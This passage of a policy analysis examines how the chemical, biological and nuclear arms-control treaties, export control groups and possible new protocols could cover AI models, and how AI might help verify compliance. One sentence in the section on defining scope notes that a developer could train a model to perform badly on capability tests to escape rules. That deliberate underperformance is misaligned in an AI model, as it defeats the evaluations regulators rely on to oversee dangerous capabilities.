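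Such a rule would apply when a digital design becomes a physical substance, regardless of which molecule a model proposes. The burden would be modest at first, since RAND found only 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. But the facilities covered would be difficult to define. The OPCW's working group describes self-driving laboratories as combinations of standard control software, synthesis modules and sensors. An ordinary university laboratory could buy these parts one at a time and cross the threshold without anyone deciding to build a new type of facility. The rule would also miss somebody who designs a poison on a private computer and makes it by hand.

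It is unclear whether members could create this category through the simplified procedure. Making a new class of laboratories submit declarations and accept inspections looks more like a new obligation than a technical change such as adjusting an existing threshold. If a government objected, the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority both whether the change was technical and whether to adopt it. Opponents would probably say the majority had used the procedure to avoid the harder amendment process. Governments that favour the idea could first declare their own automated laboratories voluntarily, which would test the definition and show whether the declared information is useful.

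Declaring facilities by capability is the most promising of these options for AI, though it is the least certain legally. Listing families of chemicals is still worthwhile for agents that chemists already understand, but no list can cover everything a model might generate.

### The BWC's reporting forms

BWC members exchange their confidence-building measures on a set of lettered forms. Form A covers high-security laboratories and biological defence programmes, Form B unusual outbreaks, Form C scientific publications, Form E laws, Form F past weapons programmes and Form G vaccine plants. Members deleted Form D in 2011. According to a United Nations transcript of a 2025 briefing, they have not changed the forms since, and the 2011 changes were minor. The current forms are therefore older than any of the AI systems that concern members today.

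None of the forms has a question on AI, though a government could mention AI when describing its defence research. Members could add questions to the existing forms. In Form A, for example, they could report whether a defence programme trains AI models on data about dangerous pathogens, and who reviews that work. They could describe their policy on publishing model weights in Form C, and any laws on testing biological design tools or screening DNA orders in Form E.

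Members would get much more useful answers by asking about a few specific activities, such as training models to predict how a pathogen could spread more easily or evade vaccines, than by asking about "AI-enabled research" in general. Biologists now use AI for so many ordinary tasks that a large country might have to list most of its laboratories in response to the general question, and a small one might not know where to begin. Even with the narrower questions, governments would have to decide how much to disclose, because a detailed description of a successful model could help a hostile programme.

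#### The proposed review

The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft report proposed a review of the declaration forms, open to all interested members. The review would begin at the tenth review conference, due by 2027, and consider both revisions and new measures. Members would then review the forms once in every five-year cycle. The draft's section on confidence-building doesn't mention AI, but it wouldn't prevent a government from raising the subject.

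Members have since negotiated over that section. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia pressed for language on considering existing proposals, including its own on military laboratories overseas. A question on AI could compete with that proposal, which other governments may see as aimed at the United States. On the last day of the session, Peru's facilitator offered a text that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary transparency measures, and Iran and the United States asked for more time (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Delegations agreed on an updated paragraph that afternoon, which provisionally completed the section.

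A review every five years would be a great improvement on the present pace, but it would still be slow for AI. If members added detailed questions in 2027 and next revised them in 2032, several generations of design tools would appear in between. The questions would go out of date more slowly if they asked about the purpose of the research and its safeguards, which change less often than the names and sizes of models.

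#### Who would answer

A revised form can help only if governments return it. *BWC confidence building measures* reports that no more than half of the members submitted anything in any year before 2021. Participation has since risen to a peak of 113 reports by September 2025. CBW Events describes an August 2025 briefing at which Daniel Feakes, head of the convention's support unit, noted that submissions were rising, especially from governments reporting for the first time.

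Members disagree about whether they have to take part in the measures, which they described in 1986 as "politically binding". Some governments take this as an obligation, others as encouragement. A longer form might discourage the countries that have only just started to report. The Working Group's draft sensibly suggests that governments that struggle with the forms could submit them in stages, with training and help from the support unit.

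Low participation matters less for AI than for disease outbreaks, which can start anywhere. The United States and China, home to many of the leading AI developers, already submit reports regularly. The greater weakness is that nobody checks the answers. The BWC has no formal arrangement even for summarising the reports, so a government comparing national AI policies would have to read them all itself. Under the 2025 draft, the support unit would compile factual information on submissions, which might reveal trends but would not check whether a state had left out a secret programme.

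New questions would still be worth adding, because they would take little effort and would oblige officials to find out what their own defence laboratories are doing with AI. Other members would learn much less about private companies unless governments first required those companies to report.

### The suppliers' export lists

Countries that export sensitive goods coordinate their controls through informal groups. The members agree on common lists, but each government issues its own licences under its own law.

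| Group | Related treaties | Participants | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | BWC and CWC | 42 countries and the European Union, without China or Russia | Chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment, with related technology and some software |
| Zangger Committee | NPT | 39 countries, including China and Russia | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | NPT | 48 countries, including China and Russia | Nuclear and dual-use items, with related technology and software |

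The Zangger Committee has the narrowest task. It interprets the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, and it leaves technology and software largely to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The other two groups define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. They generally control software that has a particular connection to listed equipment, such as a program written to run a sensitive machine tool.

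None of the three groups appears to name AI models on its lists. The nearest entry, which the Australia Group agreed in 2021, covers software that works with certain DNA synthesis machines and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequences. An AI design tool supplied with such a machine might fit that description, but a tool that produces the same sequence with no connection to the machine probably would not.

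A general model fits the definition of technology poorly because its weights are not instructions for any particular listed item. However, if the model gave a foreign user detailed, unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin, those instructions could count as controlled technology even though the weights never left the company's server. Remote laboratories raise a similar difficulty. According to a SIPRI paper cited by the OPCW's working group, they may transfer both physical materials and intangible technology, with a website as the only contact between customer and operator.

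Open-weight models could also escape control because the groups exempt information in the public domain, which anyone can obtain and is free to pass on. A developer who publishes a model's weights for everyone could argue that no licence is necessary, while one who sends the same weights privately to a single foreign laboratory could not rely on the exemption. The exemption makes sense for scientific papers, which it exists to protect, but for model weights it favours public release, which nobody can reverse.

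Australia Group members also have "catch-all" controls, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials have warned, that the buyer may want it for chemical or biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar provision for nuclear explosives. These controls resemble the general purpose criterion and could already apply to an AI model without adding it to a control list. They work best when a company can identify its customer, and they hardly work for a model that anyone can download.

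In January 2025 the United States went further and listed model weights by name, in a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Because the threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, it would have covered large general models and missed most biological design tools, which are much smaller. A list meant to prevent weapons of mass destruction would have to describe what a model can do, and exporters would need an agreed test for those capabilities.

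#### Clubs outside the treaties

Many governments object that export control groups such as the Australia Group choose their own members and set their lists by consensus, without giving importing countries a vote. Most members of the BWC and the CWC do not belong to the Australia Group, yet its lists affect what they can buy. Countries that complain about denied exports already see these restrictions as a breach of the treaties' promises on peaceful cooperation. Controls on AI models could widen the dispute from laboratory equipment to software used in almost every field of science.

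The suppliers mainly defend their lists by arguing that the treaties require care with exports. A state that must never help anyone acquire a biological weapon needs some way to decide which sales are dangerous, and a common list stops exporters from undercutting one another. A small group can also update a list much faster than a treaty conference can, partly because the countries most likely to disagree are absent. That absence would weaken controls on AI, because China has leading developers and is not in the Australia Group. If the group restricted a type of biological model, Chinese companies could still supply it unless China adopted a similar rule.

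An Australia Group listing could also have legal effects outside the group, because Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" by reference to multilateral arrangements as well as treaties. If those arrangements include the group, one entry agreed by its members could oblige all other states to control a class of AI models. Supporters might welcome this, but governments outside the group would have good reason to reject that reading of the resolution.

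The Australia Group would face less resistance and achieve more by extending its existing equipment entries. Automated synthesis machines are physical goods that customs officers can stop and buyers cannot copy for free. Such controls would not stop a weapons programme from using a model, but they could make it harder for the programme to turn the model's designs into material.

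## Binding amendments and new protocols

Governments would need new treaty law to outlaw a kind of AI model everywhere or give every developer the same duties, because an export list can only restrict who buys a product. They could amend an existing treaty or write a protocol, a separate agreement that is attached to a treaty and that states join individually. Governments have never amended the articles of the BWC, the CWC or the NPT. They have negotiated protocols to strengthen the BWC and nuclear safeguards, but only the safeguards protocol took effect.

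### What each treaty requires for an amendment

*Article XI* of the Biological Weapons Convention lets any party propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it. The article does not provide for a conference, vote or deadline. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article VIII of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, both require a vote and let a third of the members call a conference. The figures below are based on current membership.

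| | BWC | CWC | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 189 | 193 | 191, counting North Korea |
| Requests needed for a conference | None required | 65, within 30 days | 64 |
| Votes needed to adopt | Not specified | 97 in favour and none against | 96, including every state with a veto |
| Acceptances needed | 95 | Every state that voted in favour | 96, including every state with a veto |
| States with a veto | None | All of them | The five nuclear-weapon states and all other parties on the IAEA's Board |
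| States bound | Only those that accept | All parties | Only those that ratify |

The CWC's rule is the hardest to satisfy, because an amendment needs at least 97 votes in favour and none against. The 2021 understanding on sedative aerosols, which passed by 85 votes to ten, would have failed both tests as an amendment. Even if no state votes against an amendment, every government that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect. If 150 states vote yes and the other 43 abstain, one slow parliament among the 150 can delay the amendment indefinitely. Once all 150 have ratified, the amendment also binds the 43 that abstained.

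The NPT gives fewer states a veto, but they include the ones most likely to use it. All five nuclear-weapon states must approve and ratify an amendment, as must every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the text circulates. The Board has 35 seats. The nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of them and India, which never joined the NPT, holds another, so about 34 governments have a veto, or 33 when Pakistan is also on the Board. A government that leaves the Board a month after the text circulates keeps its veto for as long as ratification takes. Any one of the four nuclear-weapon states that voted against Mexico's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control could stop an amendment on the subject.

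The BWC looks easier to amend, since no state has a veto and only 95 need to accept (96 if SIPRI's count of 190 parties is right). But collecting acceptances is slow even when few governments object. In October 1999 the IAEA's members approved a change to the article of its Statute on the Board's composition. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the membership, or 120 states. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), 68 had accepted it by June 2025, 42 of them by the end of 2005 and only 26 in the two decades since. China, Russia and the United States were not among them. At that pace, an AI amendment to the BWC would still be well short of 95 acceptances after 25 years.

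### Members bound by different texts

When an amendment binds only the states that accept it, a treaty ends up with two versions in force. Under the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the amended version applies between two states that have both accepted the amendment, and the old version applies if only one has. A state that joins the treaty later normally takes on the amended version, but the old one governs its relations with members that never accepted the change.

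If 95 of the BWC's 189 members accepted an amendment that made an AI model trained for weapons work a prohibited item, it would bind only those 95. If Norway accepted and Chile did not, Norway would owe the other 94 accepting states a duty not to transfer such a model to anyone, but it could not hold Chile to the same duty. The amendment would apply in 4,465 of the 17,766 pairs of member states, about one in four.

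In practice, Norway could hardly keep a banned model for use against Chile alone, so it would have to obey the new rule everywhere, while states outside the amendment would not be bound by it. The amendment might still be worthwhile if the 95 states that accepted it included the countries with the leading AI developers. The greater danger is that Chile could argue that members would not have needed an amendment if Article I already covered models. The amendment might therefore weaken the ban for the 94 states that stayed out.

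### Iran's proposal to add "use"

Members faced a version of this problem in 1996, when Iran proposed adding the word "use" to Article I and to the BWC's title. Iranian soldiers and civilians had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, and Iran wanted the treaty to ban use explicitly rather than leave the ban to be inferred.

Other members mostly agreed with the aim but not the method. They thought the convention already banned use by implication, and that an amendment would cast doubt on that reading. Until every member accepted it, some states would have an explicit duty not to use biological weapons, while others would appear to have no such duty. Some members also worried that opening the text to change would lead other governments to propose their own amendments.

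The conference took note of the proposal and invited members to send their views to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A majority of members could then have asked for a conference to decide on it, but no such conference ever met. Instead, the members adopted the understanding on use in the same final declaration. Draft wording from the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) repeats that understanding, describing any use without a peaceful purpose as "effectively a violation of Article I".

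Iran's amendment would have made the ban on use explicit, but members would have spent years collecting acceptances for a rule that nearly all of them already recognised. An amendment confirming that the BWC covers pathogens designed with AI would be just as hard to justify. The case for amending is stronger where the existing wording is an obstacle, as with the phrase "designed to use" and the list of recipients in Article III, which omits private groups. Borkar and colleagues' proposal to add computer code to the definition of a weapon is another such case, and is best pursued openly through an amendment under Article XI.

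### The protocol that failed in 2001

A protocol leaves the original treaty unchanged, which avoids most disputes over what its text meant. The BWC's members came close to adopting one. In 1994, a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to write a legally binding agreement to strengthen the convention, including by checking compliance. The group began work in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

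Each party would have declared its biological defence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities that worked with listed agents or had large production equipment. Inspectors would have made short visits to declared sites chosen at random, and a party could have asked for clarification of a declaration that looked wrong. A state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a facility or an unusual outbreak. Parties would also have promised technical cooperation, which mattered to developing countries.

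A new organisation, built much like the OPCW, would have run all this through an executive council and a technical staff. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft articles also provided for a conference of the parties that could meet as a review or amendment conference. The protocol would therefore have had its own amendment procedure, separate from Article XI.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that further drafting would not save it. He said the measures would not let anyone verify compliance, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can contain the same equipment and a cheat could leave a site undeclared. Visits, he argued, would risk exposing American biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls such as the Australia Group's.

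Supporters, including European governments, replied that nobody had promised detection would be certain. They argued that declarations would give governments a baseline, so an undeclared plant would itself be evidence if discovered, and that the chance of a visit would make cheating harder. They pointed to the CWC, which lets inspected companies cover equipment and restrict access to protect their secrets. Critics of the decision also noted that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits before their government rejected the result as too weak to work.

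Supporters answered the objections about secrecy and deterrence well, but they never had a convincing answer to the objection about identical equipment. AI makes that objection harder to answer, since the same model file may be able to design both vaccines and toxins. The group worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to end the talks, and nobody can know how many other governments would have ratified.

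The group with the 1994 mandate still legally exists. According to the BWC Working Group's draft report, when members created the present Working Group in 2022, they stated that their decision did not "supersede, supplant or change" the 1994 mandate. They also allowed the new group to consider "possible legally-binding measures". CBW Events records that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" during a discussion of verification in August 2026.

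### The nuclear protocol of 1997

Nuclear inspectors gained wider powers in the 1990s without an amendment to the NPT. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency already had the authority to introduce some new measures, such as environmental sampling at declared facilities. Other measures required new legal authority, so the agency's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

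Article III of the NPT made this possible. It obliges each non-nuclear state to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and leaves the details to that agreement. The agency could therefore offer each state an addition to its own agreement. A state that wants the protocol negotiates it with the agency, the Board approves it, and it takes effect when the state signs or ratifies it. No other government has to agree, except as a member of the Board. The BWC has no article that leaves the details to separate agreements, and no agency for states to sign them with.

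The protocol is a useful precedent for AI because it covers research that involves no nuclear material. A state must describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, wherever it takes place, if the government funds, authorises or controls the work. The state must also make every reasonable effort to find out about and report private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment. The definition of research and development leaves out basic and theoretical research. A state would probably have to declare a government project that used AI to improve a centrifuge, but probably not one that used AI to design a warhead, because warheads are not part of the fuel cycle.

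Two annexes list the manufacturing activities that states must declare, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and the equipment whose export they must report. The Board can change either annex on the advice of a group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later without ratification, much faster than under the CWC's simplified procedure. But the Board appears never to have used this power, so the lists still reflect the technology of the 1990s.

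Opt-in adoption also leaves coverage incomplete. At the end of 2024, 27 years after the additional protocol was introduced, about a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements still did not have one in force, including Brazil, Egypt and Iran. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol for limited periods but never ratified it. A state with something to hide can decline, although declining attracts attention, and since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has made the protocol a normal condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology.

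### An illustrative AI protocol to the BWC

The following sketch borrows from both precedents. No government has proposed it.

An AI protocol to the BWC could, for example, ban parties from training, adapting, using or transferring any AI model for a purpose that Article I of the Convention prohibits, and from knowingly helping anyone, including a private person, to do so. It would define a "covered model" as an AI model that exceeds a level set in an annex for its ability to help people design, produce or enhance biological agents or toxins. Each party would report every year the covered models that its agencies train, fund or use, the purpose of the work and the body that reviews it. It would also name the developers of covered models under its jurisdiction. Each party would require developers to test a model before release if they trained it with more than 10^25 operations or mainly on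 biological data, and would require the developer of a covered model to keep its weights secure until a national regulator approves the safeguards. The parties could change the annex by a two-thirds vote, on scientific advice, and a change would take effect after four months, except for a party that objects within that time. The protocol would take effect when 20 states have ratified it, including China or the United States.

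Article 2 would settle two doubts about the BWC's wording for states that joined. Training a model for a weapons programme would be a breach whether or not it counts as "development", and helping a militant group would be as illegal as helping a government. The word "knowingly" would protect a company or ministry that shares a general model in good faith.

The declarations follow the nuclear protocol in requiring the most information about government-funded work. Covering military laboratories would revive the American objection of 2001, so the article requires states to declare a project's existence and purpose but not its results. Even this limited requirement would help investigators later. If they found a covered model that a defence ministry had trained but not declared, the omission would itself be a breach, and they would not have to prove a hostile purpose.

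Article 4 could apply to companies only through national laws. It would not affect model weights that are already public, and a developer could avoid it by moving to a country outside the protocol. The parties would also need more staff to handle declarations and organise scientific advice, because the four officials in the BWC's support unit could not add this to their present work.

Because Article 5 gives parties a right to object, they could again be bound by different texts, though only of the Annex. A stricter rule would bind every party to each change, as the nuclear protocol does. But many parliaments would hesitate to ratify a protocol that let other countries set new duties for their companies with four months' notice.

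The entry-into-force clause is the provision most likely to ruin a protocol. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, nine of which have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Requiring ratification by both China and the United States would give each a similar veto. If neither were required, the protocol might bind 20 governments whose countries have no leading AI developers. If either one were enough, the protocol could take effect with only one of them bound, but that country's companies would complain about accepting duties that their main competitors don't have. The drafters could address this complaint by delaying Article 4 until both countries had joined.

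Supporters could write a new protocol without consensus in Geneva, because states may conclude a further agreement among themselves if it doesn't harm the other parties or defeat the treaty's purpose. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons similarly negotiated their own treaty in 2017, but it doesn't bind any of the nine states that have them.

### Defining the scope

A protocol could define the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, their capabilities, or their owners' intended uses. The sketch uses all three because each alone misses important cases.

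| Case | Computing power | Measured capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons laboratory secretly trains a small genome model | Missed | Covered only if an outsider can test it | Covered, if others can prove the purpose |
| A company trains a large chatbot that gives expert help with pathogens | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| A company trains a large model to make videos | Covered needlessly | Left alone | Left alone |
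| A user retrains a downloaded model on virus data | Usually missed | Covered only if someone tests the new version | Depends on the user's aim |

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer knows the figure before training starts, but it is a poor guide for biology. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying these two numbers and then by six, which gives about 2.2 × 10^24. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one forty-fifth of the threshold in the withdrawn American export rule.

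A fixed computing threshold also becomes a poorer measure of capability as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing after about 27 months. Lowering the threshold to account for this would cover more and more harmless systems.

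Capability is closer to what governments fear, but it is expensive to establish. Even the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Developers can run written tests in a day, but a model's good score on virology questions doesn't show that someone using it could grow a virus. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could train its model to do badly on the tests. Testing has to come after training, when somebody could already steal the weights.

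The BWC already uses purpose as its test, and no other test would cover a small model in a secret laboratory. But a purpose test would not cover a company that is about to publish a dangerous model without hostile intent, and it does not tell an honest government what to declare. The sketch therefore uses purpose for the ban, computing power or biological training data to decide which models developers must test, and capability to decide which ones they must protect. If a state trained a small model in secret, only the ban would apply.

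### Proposals for binding rules

The most prominent recent call for a new rule came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who spoke by video to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) describes the session, which France convened, as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements that every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) adds that he wanted better evaluation systems and common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) says he also asked for international reporting of serious incidents, and notes that the United States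 opposed a global regulator.

Such a ban would change little for the 189 members of the BWC, which have already promised never to make biological weapons by any method. It could have more effect on the eight UN members outside the convention and on private groups. If it covered training a model as well as producing a biological agent, it could also define when a breach begins. The ban's value would depend on its wording, but none of these three reports mentions any draft text.

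The UN Security Council could act faster than any treaty conference. A binding resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, and it applies at once to all 193 UN members. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can legislate for all states. A new resolution could add AI models to 1540's definition of "related materials", which would end the circular argument over whether states must control them. However, many governments dislike having 15 states make law for the rest, and any of the five permanent members could veto a rule it found inconvenient.

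Amodei had earlier hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on a ban when they met that month. *Silly* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, objected that the United States could not detect Chinese violations, because AI work takes place behind closed networks and leaves no trace comparable to that of a nuclear test. This is a serious objection to limits on AI development in general, but it has less force against this ban, because both countries have already renounced biological weapons and neither would give up anything it may lawfully do. The risk is that governments would treat an unverified promise as a reason to spend less on defence against disease. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that any coordination with authoritarian governments has to take the difficulty of verification seriously.

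The summit led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then he was focusing on legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits for the most advanced models, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development. In June he had already asked for mandatory American testing for biological weapons risks. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position. The company does have a commercial interest in which rules governments choose, which is a reason to examine its proposals carefully but not evidence that they are wrong.

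Governments have made few proposals of their own for binding rules on AI and these weapons. Kazakhstan (2024) drafted a statute for a new international agency for biological safety, which would run the system of confidence-building measures from the day the statute enters into force. The agency would also have to support investigations of alleged biological attacks with all the means it has, if the UN Secretary-General or the member state that requested the investigation asked for help. Such an agency could supply the staff that an AI protocol would need, but states would have to ratify the statute first.

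Other proposals would regulate AI directly and leave the weapons treaties unchanged. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence. Some researchers want a separate treaty, led by China and the United States, to prevent the premature development of AI far more capable than people. It would cap the computing power used in training and verify compliance by tracking specialised chips. Like other computing thresholds, the cap would not cover most biological design tools.

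## Verifying compliance when AI is involved

Governments bound by a rule on AI and weapons would need a way to tell whether others were keeping it. People use "AI verification" to mean two tasks. One is using AI to check compliance with a treaty, for example by searching trade records for signs of a secret anthrax programme. The other is checking whether a state's AI work complies, for example whether a defence ministry has trained a model to design pathogens. A tool that did the first task well could be useless for the second, because a state can train a small model without leaving a trace in trade records or published research.

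### The American proposal for the BWC

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the recent pandemic and said many countries were continuing very risky research. The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had rejected the BWC's draft protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since, though the Biden administration had proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events.

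Trump did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the government published no accompanying plan. The post also repeats an unconfirmed rumour in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which would explain the lack of a plan.

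At the General Assembly's disarmament committee later in 2025, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, SIPRI reports. They submitted no working paper on it to the BWC Working Group that December, but Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented it at a lunchtime event in Geneva on the 15th. He suggested AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source and screen DNA orders. He also said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

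Officials from three other departments then described uses for AI such as modelling threats, tracking epidemics and developing drugs. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep states confident in it. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided these questions, which any real system would have to answer.

Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant". Russia had no text to accept, so the praise did not commit it to anything, and in December it blocked the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting. Fluegel found both strong scepticism and enthusiasm about AI among specialists, but none of them thought it could close the verification gap alone. He still urged BWC members to treat the speech as a political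 opening. For example, they could invite the United States to supply AI tools to poorer members for medical research and reporting, which would give an administration keen to export American AI a reason to stay involved. By early December, he thought the opening was already closing because the United States had not followed up.

There is no public evidence that an AI system for verifying the BWC exists, even as a prototype. Proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the BWC are largely untested, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). The paper adds that governments had not yet used AI even for their routine BWC reports. CBW Events' daily accounts of the Working Group's two sessions up to August 2026 record American arguments about the scope and legal status of verification, but no American proposal for an AI system.

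### What AI could help to check

DiNanno's suggestions and the SIPRI paper by Smith and colleagues include more modest jobs that AI might do. In each, software would pick out material for a person to examine.

| Use | Inputs | Output | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing declarations | Annual reports, national laws, earlier reports | Gaps and contradictions to ask about | Clerical mistakes that look like concealment |
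| Searching open sources | Scientific papers, patents, job adverts, satellite images | Projects and sites that deserve a closer look | Too much attention to countries that publish a lot, and none to secret work |
| Analysing trade | Customs records, export licence applications | Unusual buyers or combinations of equipment | Misclassified goods, and alerts about ordinary vaccine makers |
| Analysing DNA orders | Ordered sequences, customers' identities | Orders to investigate | Alerts about legitimate pathogen research, and missed orders split between suppliers |
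| Looking for genetic engineering | Genomes from patients or the environment | The likelihood that someone engineered an organism, and a possible laboratory | Natural features that look artificial, and blame for the wrong laboratory |
| Monitoring laboratory records | Inventories, door logs, equipment data | Departures from routine | Alerts about new but harmless work, and acceptance of falsified records |

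Declarations are the easiest material to obtain, but many are missing, which limits what software can check. Smith and colleagues report that 136 of the BWC's 189 members had submitted at least one confidence-building report since 2020, and only 60 had done so every year. As of mid-2025, 35 had never submitted one. Most contradictions in the existing reports are probably innocent, because the official who compiles a report depends on information from several ministries. It is therefore better to use the software as Smith and colleagues suggest, with each government checking its own report before sending it.

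Companies and regulators already have some experience using AI in export control. Smith and colleagues found that general language models often misclassify products when given an export control list and a technical description. The lists contain layered conditions and exceptions, and a model that misses one may flag harmless equipment as needing a licence or clear a controlled item. Some companies have had more success with tools that ask the exporter a series of questions and pass difficult cases to compliance staff. South Korea's nuclear control institute uses an AI system to initially classify the many items in a reactor export. These tools help officials process licences, but an international body looking for a hidden weapons programme would also need trade data from many countries, which governments and companies usually keep confidential.

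DNA suppliers' order records raise the same difficulty. If suppliers pooled these records, software could spot a dangerous sequence that a customer had ordered in pieces from several suppliers. But the pooled records would also reveal customers' unpublished research, so suppliers would want strict limits on access.

Tools that detect engineering in a genome could help investigate a suspicious outbreak. Some search for fragments left behind by common laboratory techniques, and others are trained to recognize the design habits of particular laboratories. In a public competition in 2020, the best programs ranked the right laboratory first about four times in five, out of more than a thousand candidates. But the competition used small loops of DNA from a public repository, and every candidate laboratory had contributed examples. A secret laboratory would have contributed none, so a program could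 only attribute its work to another laboratory or fail to identify one. Evidence of engineering also wouldn't prove a breach, since scientists routinely engineer viruses to make vaccines.

Laboratory records could give inspectors the most detail. Many laboratories now keep digital inventories, door logs and equipment data, and drug manufacturers already use AI to find faults and abnormal operation in their plants. A similar program might detect that a stock of bacteria had shrunk although nobody had recorded an experiment. This would work only where a state allowed access to the records.

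### Why a 99% accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Weapons programmes are rare, which limits what even a very good detector can do. Suppose an agency uses AI to examine records from 100,000 biological laboratories, ten of which secretly work on weapons. The detector flags 99% of the weapons laboratories and clears 99% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
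| Weapons laboratories | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Innocent laboratories | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| All laboratories | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

The agency would receive about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten would be real. A laboratory that the detector flagged would have slightly less than a 1% chance of being a weapons site. Statisticians get this result from Bayes' rule, which divides the real alerts by all alerts:

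(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

False alarms outnumber real ones because 1% of a very large number of innocent laboratories is much more than 99% of ten guilty ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to clear about 99.99% of innocent laboratories.

One inspection team spending two weeks on each alert would need about 39 years to investigate them all. The political damage might be a bigger problem than the workload. About a thousand law-abiding laboratories would come under suspicion, and a government that was hiding a programme could correctly reply that the system's alerts were nearly always wrong.

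If a second test were also 99% accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would reduce the 1,010 alerts to about 20, half of them real. But two programs that read the same records will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test would be much more useful if it drew on different evidence, such as a visit or a sample.

The detector's alerts would also be more reliable if the agency used it only where it already had grounds for suspicion. Suppose intelligence had narrowed the search to 20 laboratories, including all ten weapons laboratories. The same detector would then flag an average of 9.9 weapons laboratories and 0.1 innocent ones, so about 99 alerts in 100 would be real. A treaty body would therefore gain more from using AI to investigate specific suspicions than from using it to monitor the world's laboratories continuously.

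Nobody could confirm the 99% accuracy figure. Developers measure a detector's accuracy on cases where they know the answer, but historians have documented only a few secret biological weapons programmes in detail, such as the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and those predate digital laboratory records. A state that learned what the detector looked for could also change its behaviour, so accuracy on past cases would be a poor guide to accuracy on future ones.

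### What an inspector could observe about AI work

Inspectors examining a state's AI work would face different difficulties. Suppose a future agreement let them visit a defence laboratory that says it uses AI to design vaccines. They could examine the laboratory's computers, training data, model performance and connections to physical experiments.

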